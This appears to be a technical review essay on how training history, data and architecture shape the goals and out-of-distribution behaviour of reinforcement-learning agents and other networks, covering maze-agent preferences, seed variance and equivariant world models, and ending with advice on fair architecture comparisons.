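In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects its goals. They trained 298 agents, all with the same shallow convolutional network, in random 8-by-8 mazes. Each agent first trained for 3 million steps to reach one object, such as a blue diamond. Most then trained for another 3 million steps to reach a second object. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

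The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never been a training goal. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that the agent would choose $A$ over $B$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

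where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would choose more often in the remaining quarter with 89.7% accuracy, leaving out near-ties. This is a measure of consistency, because it predicts some of an agent's choices from its other choices. It shows that agents had fairly stable rankings of objects, even though training had never asked them to choose between most of these pairs.

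Brown and Young based their other main findings on the 108 agents trained without distractors. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour, but the ranking depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

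Early goals also persisted. An agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses became more attracted to red, but was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

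### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences without simulating the network. It describes an agent with 10 numbers, $w$, one for each colour and shape. If $\phi$ marks the features of an object, the object's value is $\phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects others. Training on a goal $\phi$ without a distractor raises the goal's value towards a fixed target, $1/\tau$. If training continues until the value reaches the target, the new numbers are

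$$w = w_0 + \left(\frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\right) S^{T}\phi$$

where $w_0$ holds the numbers from before that stage. The numerator is the shortfall, meaning the target minus the goal's current value. In the simplest case, features don't affect one another, and the goal's colour and shape divide the shortfall between them in fixed proportions.

Suppose the target is 3, every value starts at zero, and two thirds of any shortfall goes to shape and one third to colour. An agent trains first on a blue diamond and then on a blue cross.

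| | Diamond | Cross | Blue | Blue diamond in total | Blue cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the blue diamond | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After the blue cross | 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, the blue cross already has a value of 1 because it is blue. The shortfall is only 2, so "cross" gains 1.33 and "blue" gains 0.67. Without the first stage, "cross" would have gained 2. "Diamond" keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the blue diamond over the blue cross about two thirds of the time, although it trained on the cross most recently. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the effects Brown and Young observed: old values persist, shared features grow stronger and new features develop less.

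In the real method, the researchers fit $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value to the agents' behaviour. This takes a total of 57 numbers for all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. The fitted model identified the preferred object from the training history with 87.7% accuracy, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the same agents used for fitting, but the model's error barely rose when the researchers held back a quarter of the training histories.

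The full model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training, so earlier training mattered. The order of the stages mattered much less, because a version that treated both stages as simultaneous was right 87.1% of the time.

These results are evidence about training history, because every agent had the same architecture. The values in $S$ might differ for another architecture, and comparing them would be one way to measure how architecture affects goals. Each agent trained with only one seed, but there were enough similar agents that chance is unlikely to explain the overall patterns.

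### Does convolution favour colour or shape?

Brown and Young attribute the stronger influence of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, but other experiments make this explanation hard to accept in general.

| Study | Network | Usual preference |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | deep convolutional | colour |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek | the same | depends on colour channel and seed |
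| Brown and Young | shallow convolutional | shape, especially crosses |

The studies differ in their objects, colours and backgrounds as well as their networks. A difference in background could reverse the preference without any change in architecture, though neither study tests this. On a black background, a red object doesn't appear in the green channel at all. Brown and Young's agents had to find black objects, so their floor must have been lighter. On a pale floor, red and blue objects both appear as dark shapes in the green channel, where an agent could learn to recognize the shape and ignore the colour.

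An older experiment reversed the preference by changing the training data. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained a convolutional agent with an LSTM to follow one-word instructions in a simulated 3D room. One invented word, such as "dax", always referred to a black pencil. In the test, the agent heard "dax" and chose between a blue pencil and a black fork. It tended to choose by colour after learning eight colour words and eight shape words, but by shape after learning 20 shape words and no colour words.

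Hill and colleagues used this result to question an earlier finding that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, prefer shape. They argue that the preference probably comes from the labels, which distinguish objects by shape much more often than by colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports that simple networks can develop a preference for shape from fairly few categories and examples. Because networks can learn this preference so easily from data, finding it in a trained network is weak evidence about the network's architecture.

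The most direct comparison of architectures used image classifiers, which do not act. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained a perceptron, a convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer on pictures where colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the correct label perfectly, then tested them on pictures where the cues disagreed. The perceptron and the transformer relied on colour almost entirely. The ResNet also relied on it heavily but made slightly more use of the other cues. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this reliance on colour to simplicity, because many more settings of a network's weights produce a rule about colour than a rule about shape.

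We can't predict which cue an agent will follow just from knowing that it uses convolution. Convolutional networks have preferred colour in some experiments and shape in others, and networks without convolution have also preferred colour. Convolution may still affect how strong the preference is, as the ResNet result suggests.

### When the network's filters fit the world

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the network and measured which object the agent chose. In two grid worlds, MiniGrid and one inspired by Minecraft, their agents followed instructions such as "get something different from mud". A separate program broke longer instructions into single steps like this one.

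The networks differed in how well their convolutional layers fitted the grid's tiles. A kernel 3 pixels wide that moves 3 pixels at a time fits a tile 9 pixels wide, because it never covers parts of two tiles. The researchers call a network weakly aligned if its kernels and step sizes divide the tile size evenly, and strongly aligned if its final grid of features also has one cell per tile.

Each test room contained one object that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty. Reliable instructions pointed to the rewarded object, and deceptive instructions pointed to the penalized one. An agent that follows instructions should therefore score high with reliable instructions and low with deceptive ones. The table gives both scores for new instructions containing "not", where an agent that moves at random scores 1.

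| World and network | Alignment | 6 training objects | 20 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-like, Atari network | none | 3.82 / 3.81 | 3.94 / 3.97 |
| Minecraft-like, ResNet | weak | 3.52 / 3.49 | 3.09 / 1.26 |
| Minecraft-like, custom network | strong | 2.20 / 0.44 | 4.40 / 0.14 |
| MiniGrid, ResNet | none | 3.02 / 2.97 | 5.05 / 0.20 |
| MiniGrid, Atari network | weak | 2.83 / 0.44 | 2.77 / 0.34 |
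| MiniGrid, custom network | strong | 2.01 / 0.41 | 5.03 / 0.16 |

With six training objects, the unaligned networks scored about the same whether the instruction was reliable or deceptive. They moved much more effectively than a random agent, but the instruction had no effect on their choice. This resembles goal misgeneralization, since the agents kept their skills but lost the intended goal. The strongly aligned networks followed the instructions in both worlds, although their scores varied considerably across the five runs.

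Part of this effect comes from the design of the layers rather than their training. When León and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of the strongly aligned network at their random starting weights, the agent still scored about twice as high with reliable instructions as with deceptive ones.

More varied training data could make up for poor alignment in MiniGrid but not in the Minecraft-like world. With 20 training objects, the unaligned ResNet in MiniGrid did as well as the custom network, while the unaligned Atari network in the Minecraft-like world still ignored the instruction. The instruction is a separate input in MiniGrid but part of the image in the Minecraft-like world, which may be why weak alignment was enough with six training objects only in MiniGrid.

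The training procedure mattered as well. The same ResNet had struggled with "not" in the 2019 experiments by Hill, Lampinen and others, even with 40 training objects. León and colleagues got better results with 20, which they attribute to using a separate set of validation objects to choose which version of the trained network to keep.

More recent comparisons provide some evidence about agents' goals, but they vary the input encoding more than the architecture. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) identified a shortcut in *Pong*, in which the agent follows the opponent's paddle, and described it as goal misalignment. In experiments by Blüml and colleagues, object masks reduced this shortcut without a complete symbolic description of the game. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) argues that symbolic reasoning about objects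 doesn't remove the problem by itself, because the paddle and the ball still move together and the agent can't determine from their positions which one it should follow.

### Changing the training method instead

Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed how training levels reach the agent. Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\ell$ and the return of the current policy $\pi$:

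$$G(\pi;\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\ell) - V(\pi;\ell)$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Ordinary training averages over all levels, so levels with the cheese elsewhere have little effect if they are rare. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary, a program that searches for the levels with the highest regret and makes the agent train on them more often. In theory, if the agent can observe the whole level, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels.

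The tests used three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner, and ordinary training led agents to the wrong goal unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. All the regret-based methods worked with 1%, and some with less. In another world, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and ordinary training needed it to be off the dish in about 1% of levels. The most powerful regret-based method could create variants of difficult levels and had access to the best possible return in each. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero proportion tested, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one.

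In practice, a program usually has to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results. In the third environment, a game with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in the levels that mattered. The adversary therefore misjudged which levels had high regret, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs levels where the goals differ and the reward is correct. These levels must either exist in training already or be ones the adversary can create.

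### How few studies compare architectures directly

Few published studies vary an agent's architecture and measure which goal it pursues. The experiments with coins, cheese and coloured lines all used the Impala network or a close variant, and Brown and Young used a single, shallower convolutional network. León and colleagues changed the convolutional layers but kept the rest of the network fixed. Scimeca and colleagues compared very different architectures, but only as image classifiers. No study seems to have trained attention, slot-based and recurrent agents on the same ambiguous levels and compared the goals they pursue.

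Such a study would be practical. A training run in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 100 runs for each of five architectures would take roughly 330 hours if the other networks trained as quickly. The study would need that many runs because agents with the same architecture can differ so much. With only two or three runs of each, researchers could easily mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between architectures.

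## Can out-of-distribution behaviour be predicted from the architecture?

The architecture alone is enough to predict behaviour outside the training range only when it guarantees a property whatever the network's weights are. When it only makes one solution easier to learn than another, two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same test scores can respond in opposite ways to unfamiliar inputs. Sometimes it is still possible to predict that one architecture will do better than another on average over many training runs, even if nobody can tell how a particular run will turn out.

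### A hundred runs of one recipe

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) made an early measurement of this variation in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained weights and the same examples, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer.

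All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from the same source. The researchers then tested sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, while guessing would give 50%. Two random runs therefore typically differ by about 24 points, so a researcher who trained one network of each of two equally good designs could easily find a large gap between them.

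Other failures were consistent across runs. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", every run scored 4% or less at rejecting the false conclusion that the senators helped the managers. The full training setup, including the pretraining and the data, made this failure predictable.

The amount of variation can also depend on the architecture. In 2018, McCoy and others trained six types of network 100 times each on data that fitted two different rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others learned one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest. McCoy and colleagues suggest that stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence, could reduce the variation in BERT.

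### Two grammar rules in competition

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) followed this variation during training. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence (a linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). Both rules give the right answer for every training question, but the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

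All 50 seeds reached 100% accuracy on questions of the training kind. On sentences that separate the rules, a network scores 100% if it always uses the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always uses the linear one. Many runs did neither, and their accuracy swung up and down throughout training. The researchers measured accuracy every 2,000 steps and calculated the average size of the change:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left| Acc_t - Acc_{t-1} \right|$$

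where $Acc_t$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints. Over 150 checkpoints, a run that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a value of about 0.007. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a value of 0.6. The stable runs all ended at 0% or 100%, so they had committed to one rule. The accuracy of an unstable run depends partly on when training happens to stop.

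The training data largely determined which rule the networks learned. Besides questions, the networks practised copying statements, some of which had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in the second unicorn sentence. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule without such statements, but most favoured it when all the copied statements were of this kind. When these statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, the networks memorized the structures. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures, and the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule with at least 50.

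The architecture was the same in all these runs, so it could not have predicted the differences between them. Similarly, training history predicted which objects Brown and Young's agents preferred. However, Qin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by McCoy and others in which tree-structured networks consistently learned the hierarchical rule, so a sufficiently restrictive architecture can make the outcome predictable in this task too.

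### When the median hides a failure

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compares a convolutional ResNet with a vision transformer. Both were pretrained on captioned photographs and were then trained to judge whether two objects in an image were identical. The training objects came from one of four sets, and the table gives average accuracy on the other three. Each figure is based on medians over five seeds, and chance accuracy is 50%.

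| Training objects | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 83.9% | 97.8% |
| Handwritten characters | 88.9% | 82.0% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| Photographs of objects | 67.6% | 72.6% |

All eight combinations of architecture and training set scored above 97% on new objects from their own training set. The transformer trained on squiggles was the best overall, and transformers also did better on realistic images of three-dimensional objects. But the transformer generalized better for only two of the four training sets, so the architecture alone did not predict which model would generalize better.

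The medians also hide some failures. Most of the transformers trained on squiggles scored nearly 100% on the other sets, but one of the five scored much lower. Two of the five ResNets trained on characters did much worse than the rest, which scored above 80%. The other combinations of network and training did not split in this way. If one run in five fails, five new runs will all succeed about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so a laboratory could easily miss the problem.

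Choosing the seed that does best on one test set doesn't always give the best seed for another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof could guarantee that small changes to an image would not change a network's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 96.6%. For another dataset, Mars Frost, it was as low as 31.1%, so a seed that did well on one test set often did not on the other.

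Rankings of architectures can still be stable. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), the best architecture in each of 12 comparisons was the same for all three seeds. This is modest evidence, partly because two of the competing methods did not change between seeds.

### Five pairs of networks on a pushing task

An experiment on a simulated pushing task gives stronger evidence that behaviour can be predicted from architecture. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how a block moves when an agent pushes it. A planner used these predictions to choose pushes that would turn the block to a target angle. The training scenes covered one quarter of the circle of possible orientations, and the tests covered the full circle.

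Wang trained five pairs of networks, each with its own data and starting weights. One network in each pair was rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating its input rotated its prediction, and the other was an ordinary perceptron. The table gives errors in the block's final angle.

| | Equivariant network | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 3,360 | 18,952 |
| Average error, familiar orientations | about 11° | about 14° |
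| Average error, unseen orientations | 10.0° | 23.2° |
| Change in each of the five runs | −3.8°, −1.0°, −0.3°, −0.1°, +0.3° | +4.5°, +7.1°, +10.3°, +10.7°, +15.2° |

The two designs did about equally well at familiar orientations, so poor learning in training doesn't explain the difference. Every perceptron lost more accuracy than any equivariant network. The average loss was 9.6 degrees, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 to 14.5 degrees after the usual correction for having only five runs.

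If the architecture made no difference, the perceptron would be equally likely to lose more or less than its partner. The chance of all five pairs agreeing in the predicted direction would then be

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{32} \approx 3.1\%$$

This figure is appropriate only because theory predicted the direction. If agreement in either direction would have counted as a finding, the chance would be 1 in 16, or 6.25%. A two-sided test that uses only the direction of each difference therefore can't reach the conventional 5% threshold with five pairs, however large the differences are. Wang faced this limit in another experiment, which compared the two designs in 25 conditions. In one condition, the perceptron had the lower median error over five seeds (0.751 against 0.778) but the higher one over ten (0.797 against 0.772).

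Five seeds also can't rule out occasional failures. If a share $q$ of runs fails, the probability that all five succeed is $(1-q)^5$, which is 5% when $q$ is 45%. Even after 50 successes in a row, a failure rate of up to about 6% would be plausible. New seeds only repeat the same comparison, so they can't show whether the result would hold for another task, simulator or non-equivariant design.

### Properties that training cannot override

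For the equivariant network, the main evidence is a proof that covers every seed. Let $E(s)$ be the network's description of a scene $s$, and $F(s,a)$ its prediction of the description after action $a$. Let $s'$ be the scene that actually follows, $g$ a rotation, and $R_g$ the matrix that applies this rotation to descriptions. Equivariance means that $E(gs) = R_g E(s)$ and $F(gs, ga) = R_g F(s,a)$. If the rotated scene develops in the same way as the original, the prediction error after the rotation is

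$$\lVert F(gs,ga) - E(gs') \rVert = \lVert R_g\,(F(s,a) - E(s')) \rVert = \lVert F(s,a) - E(s') \rVert$$

The last step holds because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The argument holds for any weights, so the result doesn't depend on the random seed or the training algorithm. The grammar networks' results could depend on both, because their design allowed weights that implement either rule.

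A network that starts out symmetric can lose its symmetry during training. Wang trained one layer whose weights started out symmetric but could change freely, and another whose form allowed only symmetric weights. The free layer drifted away from the symmetry with both training algorithms tested, while the constrained layer kept it exactly.

Wang also tried a compromise, adding an unconstrained perceptron to the equivariant network and penalizing its contribution. With a strong penalty, error was about the same at unseen orientations as at familiar ones. Weakening the penalty made behaviour at unseen orientations less predictable, and the ratio of unseen to familiar error rose towards that of an ordinary perceptron, which was between 34 and 45 in the two-dimensional version. But the weakest penalty let the network fit a world without full rotational symmetry up to 225 times better than the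 strictly equivariant network did.

The equivariant network's architecture guarantees that its error will be the same at all orientations, but the size of that error cannot be predicted from the architecture alone. In a three-dimensional task with 512 training examples, the network's error was 0.43 at all orientations, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The perceptron's error was 0.22 at familiar orientations and 3.15 at random ones.

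Each constraint protects against only one kind of change, as was true of relative positions and unordered object lists in the Atari games. Wang compared three networks on scenes with several objects. The table gives error after a change divided by error before it, as a median over five seeds.

| Network | Objects moved | Objects turned |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for every object, rotation-equivariant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
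| Same weights for every object | 1.0 | 16.7 |
| Neither property | 4.7 | 10.2 |

The networks that treated objects separately described each one relative to its own centre, so moving an object did not change its description. This did not help when the objects turned. The ratio of 16.7 looks worse than 10.2 mainly because that network had a lower error before the change. In one run, the errors after turning were 1.7 and 1.9. The objects in this test did not affect one another, so each property could hold exactly.

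An agent's behaviour also depends on parts outside the network. The planner in the five-pair experiment limited pushes to a square range of values, and a square turned by 30 degrees no longer covers the same pushes. In a test of 48 tasks with this planner, rotating the scene changed the equivariant network's error on individual tasks by as much as 34 degrees, although the average hardly moved. With a circular limit and a search that rotated with the scene, the change was below 0.0001 degrees on every task. A companion paper, *Certified World Models* (2026), reports the same invariance for three seeds. Every component that contributes to the action has to preserve the symmetry, as the exactness criterion of Rocha and colleagues implies.

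### How to test a claim about architecture

A fair test begins with a written prediction and a statement of which results would contradict it. Before running the 25-condition experiment, Wang predicted that the equivariant network would do better outside the training range in every condition, and that its disadvantage on familiar data would grow as the world became less symmetric. Neither prediction held up, because the networks nearly tied in one condition and the disadvantage barely grew. Without the written predictions, a reader might have taken the mostly favourable results as full confirmation.

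The networks should have the same number of weights, the same computing budget and the same training score. Matching all three isn't always possible, because one design may learn faster than another. Researchers can then report one comparison at equal computation and another at equal training score. Wang's perceptron had 5.6 times as many weights as the network it was compared with, but size probably doesn't explain its failure. In a related test, perceptrons with up to 313 times as many weights as the equivariant network still had much larger errors at orientations missing from the training data.

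A fair comparison should also let the rival design learn the same property from data. When Wang trained perceptrons on scenes rotated in every direction, the ratio of error on unseen cases to error on familiar ones fell to 1.06 in two dimensions and 1.46 in three. In a planning test with three seeds, the ratio fell from 1.40 to 1.07, compared with 1.00 for the equivariant network. Much of the practical benefit was therefore available without the special architecture. Similarly, ARC Prize could tell how little the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's architecture contributed only because it put an ordinary transformer through the same training.

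These checks can change a conclusion. Suppose a laboratory trains robots to find a marked crate among five and then tests them with 20. An agent that uses attention succeeds 78% of the time, and one that sums over the crates succeeds 48% of the time. The laboratory concludes that attention adds 30 percentage points. But the attention agent also has four times as many weights, receives positions relative to the robot instead of absolute ones, and solves 95% of the training rooms, compared with 85% for the other agent. Each result is an average of three seeds.

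A second laboratory matches the number of weights and the computing budget across agents, and tunes each agent until it solves 95% of the training rooms. It tests both networks with both encodings, using 20 seeds for each combination. Before testing, it predicts that attention will add at least 10 points with either encoding when there are 20 crates, and that shifting the whole room will not affect agents that use relative positions.

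| Network and positions | 20 crates | Shifted room | New crate colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, absolute | 56% | 40% | 61% |
| Sum, relative | 70% | 95% | 62% |
| Attention, absolute | 60% | 41% | 60% |
| Attention, relative | 78% | 95% | 63% |

The prediction about attention fails, because attention adds only 4 points with absolute positions and 8 with relative ones. Making the agents equally large and well trained removes 8 of the original 30 points (48% to 56%). Switching to relative positions then accounts for 14 (56% to 70%), and adding attention accounts for the last 8 (70% to 78%). If the laboratory changes the network first, attention accounts for 4 points and relative positions for 18, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain. The prediction about shifted rooms holds for both networks, as it must when their inputs are identical. Neither attention nor relative positions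 help with new colours.

Even the 8 points are uncertain. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of a difference between two rows is

$$12\sqrt{\frac{2}{20}} \approx 3.8$$

so the 95% interval for the benefit runs from about 0 to 16 points. With three seeds, the standard error would be 9.8, and a difference of 8 points would mean very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ when the standard deviation is $\sigma$, researchers need roughly $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ seeds for each design, which is 36 in this case.

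The laboratory should also publish the result of every run. An average success rate of 78% could come from 20 agents that each succeed about 78% of the time, or from 16 that succeed 95% of the time and four that succeed 10%. Someone who plans to use a single agent needs to know which, because in the second case one agent in five would fail 90% of the time.
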